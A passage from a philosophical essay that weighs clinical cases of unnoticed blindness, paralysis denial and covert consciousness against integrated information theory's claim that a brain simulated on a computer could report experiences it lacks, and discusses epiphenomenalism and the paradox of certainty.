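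In Anton's syndrome, a person goes completely blind without realizing it. The usual cause is a stroke that damages the back of the brain on both sides. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied that she had lost her sight and gave made-up accounts of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who said he could see, although he could recognize objects only by touch and didn't blink when something came toward his eyes.

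Most of the evidence comes from single cases like these, and nobody has a good estimate of how common the syndrome is. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews it with other kinds of unnoticed visual loss. One patient in the review could not say how many fingers a doctor was holding up but insisted, "I can see well!!!" Another described a comb as a small exercise book. When the doctor suggested the image might come from memory, the patient answered that the exercise book was really there.

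These patients are at least as wrong as Joe if they have no visual experience, but they may have some. *Imagery without perception* (1995), the original report on the patient with the comb, found that a stroke had destroyed almost all of the primary visual cortex. The patient could still answer questions about the shapes of letters and the colours of objects, which suggests that the patient could still form mental images. Many of the things the patient claimed to see corresponded to sounds or touches, which the patient had apparently turned into images. If so, the patient was right to report a visual experience and wrong only about its source.

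Michel and colleagues doubt that mental imagery explains every case. Many patients deny being blind without describing anything they see, and those who recover don't usually say they realized the images were imaginary. Blind people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have complex visual hallucinations and still know that they are blind, so a patient who mistakes images for sight must also have trouble telling the two apart. If patients only deny their blindness, it is hard to know whether they have any visual experience, since the main evidence would be their own reports.

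### Visual loss that people do not notice

Smaller losses often go unnoticed too. In *hemianopia*, brain damage removes half of a person's visual field. Six studies cited by Michel and colleagues found that between 19 and 88 percent of patients were unaware of the loss. The timing of the test may partly explain this range. The study that found 19 percent tested patients within a week of their stroke. Another tested them within 24 hours and found that 62 percent were unaware, even though it had excluded people with dementia or psychiatric disorders.

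Eye diseases can have the same effect without any damage to the brain. Macular degeneration gradually destroys the centre of the retina. In a study of 153 people with the disease, 56 percent did not know they had blind areas affecting both eyes, some of them 30 degrees across. In other studies the figure was 84 and 98 percent. Glaucoma usually develops over 10 to 15 years, and only about half of people with the most common form know they have it. Some say their sight has improved.

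Michel and colleagues argue that we don't notice such losses just by having a different experience. We have to compare what we see with what we expect to see, and then revise our beliefs about our own vision when the two don't match. This can fail in several ways:

- The brain may fill in the missing part.
- The damage that removes part of a person's vision may also remove their ability to imagine what normal vision was like. This could explain why some patients only discover a loss once their sight begins to recover.
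- A slow loss may change expectations along with vision, so that no mismatch ever arises.
- The system that monitors vision may itself be damaged, or may use the information it receives badly.

On this account, Joe should notice nothing, because his chips send the same signals as his neurons did and so no mismatch arises. Michel and colleagues therefore offer a plausible mechanism for an error that Chalmers treats as almost inexplicable. But their account is about missing or degraded visual signals, and it gives no reason to think that experience can fade while those signals stay the same.

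It is also unclear whether these patients are wrong about their *experience*. A person with a blind area may have no experience of that part of the visual field, which is different from experiencing a gap there. None of us, for example, sees a hole where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Someone with macular degeneration who says "I don't see anything missing" may be describing their experience correctly but be wrong about how much of the world they can see.

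The same distinction applies to people who lose colour vision. Michel and colleagues describe a man who had lost it completely and said that every coloured object looked greyish. When doctors pointed out the problem, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. He had not found it strange to eat colourless food, because "you just know what color your food is". He was wrong about whether his vision had changed, but he seems to have been right about what he was experiencing. Joe, by contrast, would call the objects bright red even though his experience of them had faded.

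### Paralysed patients who say they have moved

Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke insist that they can move normally. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports this in 10 to 18 percent of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke, and notes that their other cognitive abilities may be preserved. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of one such patient, CR, who always said that her left arm worked perfectly. When asked to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds seemed satisfied with the result.

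According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, about a third to a half of patients claimed to have moved, depending on whether they had to move one arm or both. But some patients who deny the paralysis avoid tasks that require the paralysed limb, as if they know more than they say.

Researchers disagree about what causes the denial. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* lists several explanations. Patients may be protecting themselves from a terrible fact. One study supports this, since relatives and close associates reported that patients who denied their paralysis had more often coped by denial before they became ill. Patients may also lack the sensations that would tell them the limb is weak, or have a broader cognitive impairment. Or they may really feel the limb moving.

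If CR feels her arm move, she is wrong about her arm but right about her experience, unlike Joe. If she feels nothing and only believes that she feels it move, she is closer to Joe. If she partly knows that she is paralysed, her words don't fully express what she believes, whereas Joe has no hidden knowledge of his faded experience. The case helps IIT's defenders most if the second explanation is correct, but nobody has shown that it is.

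### Inventing reasons

People can also be confidently wrong about why they did something. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of one such "split-brain" patient and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. From a set of pictures, he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the image of the snow. Asked about the shovel, he said he needed it to clean out the chicken shed.

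Healthy people do something similar. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair, then sometimes used a trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. The volunteers detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

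Both experiments show that a sincere, fluent explanation can easily be false, even in people with no brain damage. But neither the patient nor the volunteers needed to be wrong about what they were experiencing. The volunteers saw the face in front of them but misremembered which one they had chosen. Moon and Pae explain that IIT can treat a split brain as one complex that has become two. On that view, the patient's speaking hemisphere had no experience of the snow to be wrong about and was only guessing why the other hand had picked the shovel.

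### Patients who experience more than they report

Some people with severe brain injuries may be conscious even though they don't respond to anything a doctor says. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a well-known 2006 case of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. Researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home while they scanned her brain. Each request produced a different pattern of brain activity, similar to the patterns in healthy volunteers.

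*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centres to find out how common such patients are. Examiners first tested each patient at the bedside. Within a week, researchers checked for brain responses to instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) showed a response on at least one of these tests.

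About half of those 60 already showed some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, so not all of them had seemed unconscious. The proportion also varied from 2 to 45 percent between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks. The tests also miss many people. Of the 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 had a positive scan or EEG. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) mentions a patient from an earlier study who failed such a test but later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

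Some EEG results that suggest a patient is covertly following commands may be false. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods of EEG analysis in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* and ran them on recordings from up to 974 patients who had received no commands, so any positive result was a mistake. Seven methods classified at most 6.9 percent of patients as following commands, but the other three classified between 14 and 23 percent that way. With one method, repeating the test raised the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14 percent after one run to 63 percent after seven.

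If none of the 241 unresponsive patients had been conscious, a method with a false-positive rate of 5 percent would still have picked out about 12 of them, and one with a rate of 23 percent about 55, almost as many as the 60 that Bodien and colleagues found. We can't simply subtract these numbers from their result, because their centres used several methods and many of the patients had fMRI as well as EEG. The true proportion is uncertain, but one genuine case would be enough to establish that someone can be conscious without being able to show it at the bedside.

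Anaesthesia provides another example. Surgeons often need a patient's muscles completely relaxed, and the drugs that relax them would also prevent a conscious patient from moving. In the *isolated forearm technique*, described in *General Anesthesia*, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before giving the muscle relaxant. The drug can't reach the forearm, so the patient can still squeeze the anaesthetist's hand on request. In one study, about 5 percent of patients responded just after a breathing tube was inserted, and the proportion was higher among younger patients. The researchers thought this estimate was conservative, though others dispute how often patients respond.

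Patients rarely remember any of this. If someone squeezes a hand during the operation because they are conscious, and later says they experienced nothing, their report is false. But this is a mistake about the past, explained by a gap in memory. Squeezing a hand on request also may not require experience at all.

Dreams are a more familiar case, since people may forget them before they can report them. Chalmers mentions them as an exception to his point about drowsy people, because someone who has started to dream probably is having intense experiences. A dreamer may wrongly think they are at a basketball game, but be right that they are experiencing bright colours.

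None of these people is much like Joe. The woman who imagined tennis couldn't turn her thoughts into movement, but her brain was apparently doing much of what a conscious brain does when it follows an instruction, so Chalmers can easily accept that she was conscious. These patients show that silence is poor evidence that someone lacks experience, but Joe's case requires that someone can sincerely describe an experience in detail and be wrong about it while having it.

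### Blindsight and lost imagery

People with *blindsight* have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess where a light is or which way it is moving, they can do much better than chance. Blindsight might look like the opposite of Anton's syndrome, or like losing visual experience but keeping visual function.

If a blindsight patient is right to deny seeing a stimulus, then they can tell stimuli apart without experiencing them, and they correctly report that the experience is missing. Blindsight would then show that discrimination doesn't guarantee experience, but not that someone can be wrong about their own experience. The patient's functioning is also far from normal, since they usually have to be prompted to guess about things that a sighted person would mention without being asked.

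The patient could also be wrong. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have very degraded conscious vision and say "I don't see it" because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. If so, they experience more than they report, the reverse of Joe's situation. On either interpretation, people with blindsight don't claim to have experiences they have lost.

A patient known as MX is a more interesting comparison, because his experience seems to have changed without affecting his performance. According to *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010), he suddenly lost the ability to form mental images. He reported having almost no imagery, but he scored normally on standard tests of perception, visual memory and even visual imagery.

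MX noticed the loss and reported it, as Chalmers would expect a rational person to do. For a defender of IIT, MX is evidence that normal test scores can hide a change in experience. But he began to describe his imagery differently, so something about how his brain functioned must have changed too, even if the tests didn't detect it. The replacement surgery rules out this kind of change.

### Chalmers's reply

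Chalmers sets denial of blindness aside because the patients' belief-forming mechanisms are impaired. He argues that a person in that state might believe almost anything, including that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. His claim is only about rational subjects like Joe, who talks sensibly and draws normal conclusions.

Some cases of Anton's syndrome fit this description well. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* describes a patient who also had the nihilistic delusions of Cotard syndrome, in which people may believe they are dead. It adds that most people blinded by damage to the visual cortex do not deny their blindness, so that damage alone isn't enough to produce the denial. When the damage lies earlier in the visual pathway, patients who deny their blindness tend to have frontal-lobe damage too, which can impair reasoning.

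But Chalmers's reply doesn't work for everyone who is unaware of a visual loss. Michel and colleagues say that cognitive deficits may not always contribute even to Anton's syndrome. Patients with hemianopia often accept that they have a blind side as soon as a test shows it to them, and people don't usually give up a delusion so readily. One study found that patients who were unaware of their hemianopia were overconfident when solving riddles, which is some evidence that they are overconfident about more than their vision. But overconfidence is much milder than a delusion such as believing one is Napoleon, and many healthy people are overconfident.

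The reply is least convincing for eye disease. Someone whose retina has slowly deteriorated may have a healthy brain and still not notice a large blind area. They believe their vision is normal because ordinary processes are working on poor information. A rational person can therefore be wrong about how much they see. As with any unnoticed gap, though, they may not be wrong about what their experience is like.

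Chalmers does better with the weaker claim that people who are this wrong about their experience always *function* differently too. The woman with Anton's syndrome walks into things, a man with hemianopia misses lights on one side, and a person with macular degeneration doesn't detect things in the blind area. CR's arm doesn't move. But Joe can do everything he could do before the surgery. The clinical cases may show that people's judgments about their experience can fail to match it, but they don't show that this can happen while functional organization stays the same.

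This difference is real, but medicine has no test that could have found people like Joe. Doctors conclude that a man with hemianopia lacks visual experience on his left because he can't respond to what is there. Suppose someone else lost all visual experience on the left but still noticed every light there, described it correctly and insisted that they saw it. They would pass every test, so doctors would record them as having normal vision, and Chalmers would probably count them among the many people who judge their experiences accurately.

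Any attempt to test Chalmers's claim by observation has the same problem. We discover that people are wrong about their experience only through something they do or say, so every error we find involves some difference in functioning. The lack of known cases like Joe's is therefore only weak evidence that such cases are impossible. It is also no evidence that they occur, and anyone who takes the possibility seriously has to explain why they trust their own reports.

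### An argument open to defenders of IIT

Defenders of IIT could use the clinical cases to answer Moon and Pae's objection that a rational subject could hardly be so systematically wrong about her own experience. If Michel and colleagues are right about how we notice changes, a person who never receives an error signal could be wrong for years without being irrational. Joe is in some ways more reasonable than the real patients because, unlike them, he never ignores evidence of a loss.

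The analogy may also fit some of the losses that IIT predicts better than the one Chalmers describes. Under IIT, a patient might lose one kind of experience entirely before the others begin to fade. A patient who had lost all visual experience but insisted that they could see would be more like someone with Anton's syndrome than like Chalmers's Joe, who misjudges the brightness of a colour he still experiences.

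These cases only partly resemble the replacement patient's, however. People with Anton's syndrome describe things that aren't there, or can't describe things that are. The replacement patient would describe the real players in the correct colours for as long as anyone asked. The man who lost his colour vision is also a poor match for Moon and Pae's patient Mary. He still knew that spinach is green, but he called coloured things grey when he looked at them, whereas Mary would go on saying that her tomato looked red.

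Moon and Pae could add that many of the clinical errors are temporary, and that patients often correct them after failing a task they expected to be easy. Joe will never fail such a task. If experiences must be accessible to the person who has them, as Moon and Pae require, Joe's faded experiences are much harder to make sense of than an unnoticed blind spot.

The difference is clearest during recovery. The man who lost his colour vision became aware of his condition as colours slowly came back over two months. Suppose the surgeon reversed Joe's operation, putting his original neurons back one at a time. According to IIT, the tepid pink would eventually become bright red again, but Joe would say the uniforms looked the same as ever.

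## Whether consciousness helps to cause what we say about it

If IIT is right, Joe's colour experiences could fade and return without changing what he says about them. Some critics think this is a problem for IIT's account of ordinary people too. If losing an experience makes no difference to what Joe says, perhaps the experience didn't affect what he said before the surgery either. That would be a form of *epiphenomenalism*, the view that consciousness has no effect on physical events, so the pain of a headache never causes anyone to say "my head hurts".

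IIT's proponents reject epiphenomenalism. In *Only what exists can cause*, they argue that only conscious beings properly cause anything.

### A machine that measures its own Φ

Shanahan objects to IIT in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks people can legitimately claim to know that they are conscious only if their consciousness helps to cause the claim. According to IIT, they are conscious because their brains have a high Φ, so the high Φ should help to cause it. But Tononi and his digital twin say the same things because the same signals pass through his brain and the twin's simulated brain. Those signals don't seem to depend on whether Φ is high or low.

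Shanahan illustrates such a dependence with an imaginary machine, made of biological neurons, that can calculate the Φ of any system. When someone applies it to itself, it finds a high value and reports that it is conscious. If IIT is true, it has good grounds for the report. Someone then replaces its neurons with digital parts that do the same job, so that it calculates exactly as before but has a low Φ. When applied to itself again, it reports that it is not conscious, because the hardware it examines has changed.

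Unlike the replacement patient, this machine would report its own loss. Human brains don't work this way. People were certain they were conscious long before anyone defined Φ, and they say so without first checking a scan of their wiring.

Shanahan concludes that Φ plays no part in speech, but a defender of IIT can still say that a headache is involved in the report of it. Φ is a number that summarizes how a system's parts affect one another. It can't make a neuron fire, just as traffic jams make people late but a city's average commuting time doesn't. But IIT identifies the headache with a cause–effect structure, not with Φ, and the connections that give a brain its high Φ also carry many of the signals that lead to speech. Shanahan's remaining objection is that the brain would have produced the same report with very different connections, and that nothing in it detects which connections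 it has.

### How exclusion loosens the link

The exclusion postulate further weakens the link between experience and speech. In an early version of the rule, Tononi held that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, objected that this requires giving up the attractive principle that if two beings are broadly similar in behaviour, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary history, one should not be conscious and the other unconscious.

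Under integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, two people's brains could work alike when they both say "my head hurts", but only one of them might have the headache, because in the other a larger set of units has the higher φs.

Moon and Pae cite a 2014 argument by Schwitzgebel that integrated information is nearly irrelevant to what a system does. They trace the problem to IIT's definitions, which cover only how a system's parts affect one another and leave out its inputs and outputs.

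Calling integration "nearly irrelevant" is too strong for any particular brain. If a surgeon cut the connections that integrate someone's cortex and put nothing in their place, the person would soon stop talking sensibly. Integration is irrelevant only in the sense that a differently built system could talk sensibly without it.

### Graziano's missing arrow

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks most theories of consciousness leave out half of what they need to explain. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) describes a man, Bob, who looks at an apple and says it is red. Light from the apple reaches Bob's eyes, and his visual system builds a simplified model of the apple. This model feeds into the networks he thinks with, which drive the networks that control his speech. Bob can talk about the apple only because his brain has encoded information about it.

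Bob then says that he has a subjective experience of the apple. His brain must have encoded information about that too, or he could not say it. Graziano calls the step from neurons to experience Arrow A, and the step from experience back to neurons Arrow B. IIT has an Arrow A, since it gives the conditions under which a system has experiences, but Graziano thinks it has no Arrow B. On that view, Bob might have an experience, but it would not be the reason he says he has one.

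Graziano argues that being conscious is not enough to explain why Bob says he is, because having something in your brain doesn't by itself enable you to report it. Every brain has a complex pattern of blood flow, for example, but nobody can describe their own by introspection, because the brain doesn't turn the pattern into information that reaches thought and speech.

Graziano pictures experience as something neurons give off, which could then act on them only through special receptors. IIT's proponents don't accept this picture. *Only what exists can cause* denies that the brain generates the cause–effect structure, because the structure is just the brain's causal powers, fully analysed. If experience is identical to that structure, it is already part of the brain's causal processes and needs no separate way to affect them.

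Blood flow is still a problem for IIT, though, because it is also part of the brain's physical workings, and neurons would die without it, yet our reports don't reflect its pattern. So even if the parts of a headache affect speech, IIT has to explain how someone whose structure amounts to a throbbing headache comes to say that they have a headache and that it throbs.

Graziano suggests a way for IIT to do this. Perhaps the brain detects how integrated its own information is and builds a simplified model of it, much as it builds a model of the arm. People would then describe an intangible inner feeling because that is how the model represents integration. He expects IIT's proponents to reject this idea, since it implies that integrated information without a model has nothing to do with consciousness. He also admits that nobody knows whether neurons could detect integration, and that a model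 of it has no obvious use to the brain, whereas a model of the arm helps to control the arm.

Under the revised theory, the replacement surgery must preserve the signals that make up the model, because it preserves all the patient's reports. At the end, the model would still represent a high level of integration that the hardware no longer had. Graziano mentions that people who have lost an arm often still feel it, because the brain's model of the arm remains. The patient's case would be similar, with integration missing instead of an arm. On this view, whatever leads us to say that we have experiences would still operate in the patient, so Graziano's repair means giving up IIT's conclusion about simulated brains.

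### Chalmers's meta-problem

We can ask what causes people to say what they do about consciousness without first deciding what consciousness is. Chalmers (2018) points out that he and many others say things like "it is hard to see how consciousness could be physical". He calls these statements *problem reports*, and he calls the task of explaining why people make them the *meta-problem of consciousness*. Problem reports are human behaviour, so we should be able to explain them as we explain other behaviour.

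The meta-problem is awkward for IIT because IIT's axioms are also reports about experience. People say that their experience is a single whole, and IIT's proponents explain this unity by the unity of the complex. A computer simulating one of these people would also say that its experience is a single whole. But under IIT the computer consists of many tiny complexes and has no such unity, so something else must explain what it says. Since the simulation reproduces every step that led the person to speak, the same explanation seems to work for the person.

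Chalmers develops this kind of worry into an argument from coincidence. Suppose we can explain our intuitions about consciousness by a process in which consciousness plays no part. If those intuitions are correct, that looks like luck. He thinks the most promising way to avoid the coincidence is to say that consciousness itself carries out the process, and so causes our intuitions.

He also warns against concluding that something played no part just because an explanation doesn't mention it. A physicist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by talking only about particles, but the table still played a part, because the particles make up the table. Likewise, an explanation of why you say "my head hurts" that mentions only neurons could be describing the headache in other words.

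A defender of IIT could easily give this reply if the headache were made of neurons in the way a table is made of particles. But *Only what exists can cause* explicitly denies that a conscious being's neurons are its constituents, so the paper needs a different argument.

### Why IIT denies that neurons cause speech

Most neuroscientists assume that neurons exist and that their activity and inputs are enough to cause whatever they do next. If so, a decision or a headache seems to have nothing left to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim is known for this argument. It relies on a principle of causal exclusion, under which an effect that has sufficient microscopic causes has no higher-level causes.

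IIT's proponents also think that one level of causes excludes the other, but they reverse the direction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something that exists for itself exists in the full sense. Everything else exists only for an observer.
2. Only a complex exists for itself.
3. A set of units can support only one such being, the one with the highest φs. So where there is a conscious person, the neurons of the complex do not also exist in the full sense.
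4. Only what exists in the full sense can properly cause anything.
5. So when a person decides to do something, the person causes the action, and the neurons do not.

They add a method for finding what caused what. For two successive states of a system, it measures how much the earlier state raised the probability of the later one, given what else could have happened. It then identifies the cause that loses the most when treated as separate parts. The resulting figure measures *causal strength* and is calculated in much the same way as φ.

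Suppose someone raises a hand to ask a question. The method should trace the movement back to a state of the person's complex, which is the experience of deciding to ask. If the hand rises in deep sleep because of a burst of activity in the spinal cord, the method should trace the movement back to many tiny complexes, and the cause should be much weaker. A rock that rolls into an empty car also causes the damage only in a lesser sense, since neither the rock nor the car exists for itself.

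A computer that simulates a person likewise "cannot cause" what it does in the full sense, although in everyday terms its circuits produce every word. IIT therefore implies that Tononi's experience causes his words, while his twin's words have no cause of that kind. It doesn't imply that consciousness has no effects.

Someone could object that a detailed enough model of the neurons would predict everything a person says without including experience. IIT's proponents agree, but deny that prediction shows causation. They describe two identical rows of dominoes that a single event starts falling at the same time. The fall of a domino in one row predicts the next fall in both rows, but causes only the next fall in its own row.

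The domino example is a good one, but it doesn't show that neurons are not causes. We know that a domino in one row has no effect on the other row because if we held it up, the other row would keep falling. If we silence a speech neuron, the person's words may well change, so neurons are causes by the test of intervening and watching what happens.

IIT's proponents exclude them on other grounds, namely premises 1 to 3. Someone who already accepts IIT can use the argument to show that the theory is not a form of epiphenomenalism. But a critic may doubt that a complex exists in some fuller sense than its neurons, and the argument gives that critic no independent reason to think that the complex does the causing.

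IIT's proponents do suggest an experiment. They would record people's brains while a hand moves for one of four reasons:

- a tap on a tendon triggers a reflex;
- a magnetic pulse stimulates the motor cortex;
- the person feels an urge to move;
- the person has thought about which charity should receive a donation and moves the hand to choose.

IIT predicts that the cause lies outside the main complex in the first two conditions and inside it in the others, and is strongest for the considered choice. Researchers could do the same with speech by comparing a cry of pain with a careful description of a headache.

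If the predictions held, they would support the claim that voluntary acts begin in the parts of the brain that IIT associates with consciousness. But anyone who thinks those parts support consciousness for some other reason could expect a similar result. The experiment also couldn't show whether the complex, rather than its neurons, caused the movement, because both would be in the same place at the same time.

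### What Joe believes

This account of causation gives IIT's defenders a reply about Joe that Searle did not have. In 2018 Moon and Pae found nothing in IIT about how experience affects a person's beliefs. *Only what exists can cause* now treats conscious thoughts, beliefs and doubts as parts of the experience, and therefore of the cause–effect structure. On this view, such thoughts, beliefs and doubts exist only while someone is consciously thinking them.

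If that is right, what Chalmers calls Joe's judgment could be either the processing that leads Joe to say "those uniforms are bright red", which the surgery preserves, or the conscious thought that they are bright red, which the surgery can remove. Suppose the external computer has taken over the neurons that supported this thought. Joe's mouth still produces the sentence, but he no longer has the thought. The sentence doesn't begin in his complex, any more than the hand movement does when a magnetic pulse causes it. A defender of integrated information theory could then say that Joe isn't wrong about his colour experiences, because he isn't the one describing them.

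This challenges the premise that Joe makes the same judgments as the original person. Unlike Searle, a defender of IIT can back the challenge with an account of belief.

Still, the reply works only for some orders of replacement. If the surgeon replaces the visual neurons first and leaves those that support conscious thought, the thought might survive because the computer keeps sending it the right signals. Joe would then have a conscious but false belief that he sees bright red. Nothing in IIT suggests that he would realize what was happening. Where the reply does work, we have to imagine that Joe is conscious at a basketball game and never notices that he isn't the one chatting with his neighbours.

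### What identical words can show

If IIT is right about the twin, the twin's words show that consciousness is not *necessary* for saying "I am conscious", but they don't show that consciousness doesn't cause the same words in Tononi. Similarly, a rock that breaks a window is the cause of the break even if a hammer could also have broken it and the pieces might have looked the same.

The argument from identical words to epiphenomenalism therefore needs another premise. A critic could add that Tononi and his twin speak because of their shared functional organization, and that Tononi's cause–effect structure therefore contributes nothing. But the rock and the hammer also share something, since each struck the window hard enough to break it. It would be odd to conclude that the impact broke the window and the rock did not, because the impact was the rock's. A defender of IIT can similarly say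 that Tononi's functional organization produces his words through his experience.

That is a good answer to the charge that experience does nothing, but it also limits what experience explains. The rock broke the window because of its weight and speed, and its colour made no difference. If IIT is right, two systems can differ completely in what they experience and still produce the same words, so how a headache feels seems more like the rock's colour than its weight.

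### The argument from evolution

IIT's proponents also use evolution to answer the charge that consciousness is useless. *Only what exists can cause* cites a 2014 study of animats, simulated creatures whose brains evolved in increasingly complex environments, to illustrate how selection may favour brains with a high Φ.

Moon and Pae object that a creature could have evolved without experience and still do everything that experience helps it to do. This is possible in principle, because feed-forward networks can copy what networks with feedback do, but the copies need far more parts. If neurons take a lot of resources to grow and maintain, evolution will tend to favor the compact design with feedback, which is the conscious one under IIT. An unconscious alternative could therefore be possible but have almost no chance of evolving.

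Selection would then favour integration because integrated brains can do the same things with fewer resources. It acts on what animals do and the resources their brains use, so it can't favour a headache over an unfelt state that uses the same resources and has the same effects. The argument makes it less of a coincidence that creatures who claim to be conscious are conscious, since evolved brains would usually be integrated anyway. But it doesn't explain why they describe their experiences correctly. The animat results don't explain this either, because animats don't describe anything.

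IIT's proponents would also like to recreate the four kinds of hand movement in animats, whose brains are small enough for a full calculation. This would test whether IIT's accounts of consciousness and causation fit together, but not whether either is true.

### Why the words are true

Even if a headache causes someone to say "my head hurts", IIT still has to explain why the sentence is usually right. It can do so for ordinary people. For example, a painkiller changes the state of some neurons, which changes both the cause–effect structure and what the person says. The headache and the report of it disappear together, and this happens too often to be luck.

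But the report may accompany the headache without being a response to the headache as such. Suppose people use a heat-triggered fire alarm to detect smoke. Because most fires produce both heat and smoke, the alarm is a good guide to smoke, and it misleads people only when there is heat without smoke. If IIT is right, our reports are like this alarm. They respond to the brain's functional organization, which in an ordinary brain goes together with the right cause–effect structure. Gradual replacement removes that structure but preserves the functional organization, so the reports carry on as before.

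Functionalism explains more simply why people's reports match their experiences. If functional organization determines experience, whatever produces a person's reports also guarantees the experiences they describe, so surgery that preserves that organization can't remove those experiences. This is an advantage over IIT only for someone who thinks the patient's reports stay true. A defender of IIT can reply that functionalism makes the reports true by redefining experience, just as we could make a heat-triggered smoke alarm always right by redefining "smoke" as heat.

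*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* concedes that functionalism also has trouble explaining self-knowledge, because people have no more access to their own functional organization than to their Φ. If certainty about one's own consciousness requires access to whatever consciousness consists in, functionalism can't account for that certainty either. Shanahan doubts that any theory could.

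Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance specifies which experiences accompany a given organization, but not whether those experiences have any effect, so the difficulty remains. He acknowledges that if consciousness merely accompanies the processes behind our reports, we seem lucky that the laws of nature pair those processes with the right experiences. Under different laws, the processes that accompany pain might have accompanied pleasure, and we would still have said "ouch".

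So both sides have to explain how we know about our own experience. IIT's proponents face a more specific version of this demand, because they say in detail what an experience consists of. They claim, for instance, that one spot on a screen looks as if it lies between two others because of certain relations within the complex. To show that these relations are also why people *say* it lies between them, they would have to trace the words back to the relations, and then explain why a simulation without them produces the same words.

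## Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

IIT depends on people's knowledge of their own experience. Its axioms come from introspection, and researchers test it by comparing brain measurements with what people report. But the theory implies that a patient whose brain now runs on a computer would describe a rich experience while having almost none. Some critics conclude that anyone who accepts IIT gives up the grounds for believing it.

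### The paradox of certainty

Moon and Pae direct this charge at the first axiom, that experience exists. IIT's proponents take the axiom to be certain, and Tononi has adapted Descartes's famous line to "I experience therefore I am". What Moon and Pae call the paradox of certainty goes as follows:

1. If IIT is true, a rational and attentive person's judgments about her experience can come completely apart from the experience itself.
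2. If this could happen to her, it could be happening to us. We might be "deluded zombies who think that they are conscious".
3. So if IIT is true, we can't be certain that we are conscious.
4. IIT starts from the certainty that we are conscious.
5. So if IIT is true, we have no reason to believe it.

They compare this to Descartes's demon, who could make someone believe in an external world that doesn't exist, except that here something would make us believe in a nonexistent experience.

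The argument doesn't show that IIT is false. A theory can be true even if accepting it removes the reasons for accepting it. For example, someone might decide that memory is worthless because they remember reading a study that said so. They could be right, but they would no longer have grounds for thinking so.

Step 5 claims too much. Scientists often start from assumptions they aren't certain of, and a theory whose first axiom is only very probable could still gain support from experiments. Defenders of IIT could therefore keep the axiom as a good assumption and stop calling it irrefutable. But they would then depend more heavily on experiments, which rely on reports.

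A more ambitious reply is to reject step 3 and argue that certainty rests on having an experience, not on a judgment that a simulation could share. A person with a headache has the headache itself as evidence, whereas the simulation has only the processing that produces the words "my head hurts". On this view, the person can know they are in pain even though the simulation says the same thing, just as a waking person can know they are awake even though a dreamer may be equally convinced. Chalmers says something similar about his own experience of bright red, so he cannot easily object when defenders of IIT say it.

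Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) take the same position in *When philosophical nuance matters*. They accept that people may be wrong about what they are experiencing, and rely only on the fact that people are aware of something. They quote Searle's remark that with consciousness "the appearance is the reality".

IIT's account of thought strengthens the reply. Its proponents count a conscious thought as part of an experience, so nobody can consciously think "I am conscious" and be wrong. This protects only the claim that experience exists. Moon and Pae's patient Mary might still consciously think that she sees red when she doesn't. It also gives little support to the other axioms. Someone who consciously thinks "my experience has definite borders" must be having an experience, but it doesn't follow that the experience has them.

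### Whether the reply can be put into words

The sentence "my certainty rests on the experience itself" is a report of the speaker's judgment about their own experience. Tononi's digital twin would say it too, so a listener who didn't know whether Tononi or the twin was speaking would learn nothing from it about whether the speaker was conscious.

This doesn't refute the reply, because its defenders can use the sentence to invite readers to check their own experience, without treating it as evidence. A reader with a headache can attend to the headache without taking anyone's word for it. But any certainty gained this way is only that reader's. IIT's axioms are published sentences about every conceivable experience, and their authors expect other people to check them and agree. Each person can check only their own experience, and learns about everyone else's from what they say or do. So the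 reply may give a conscious person good grounds for certainty, but no way to show anyone else that they have those grounds.

### The requirement of metacognitive access

Moon and Pae want to solve the problem by revising IIT so that a state counts as an experience only if its subject *could* become aware of it through metacognition. This differs from higher-order theories, on which an experience is conscious only when another mental state is actually directed at it. Moon and Pae accept that people have experiences they never reflect on, but they find the idea of an experience permanently out of its subject's reach unintelligible.

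They suggest that a version of the theory with this requirement would deserve the name "IIT 4.0", but the version that Albantakis and colleagues published under that name in 2023 doesn't include it.

The requirement wouldn't restore certainty, for the same reason that it wouldn't help Mary. It doesn't guarantee that people who judge that they are conscious really are.

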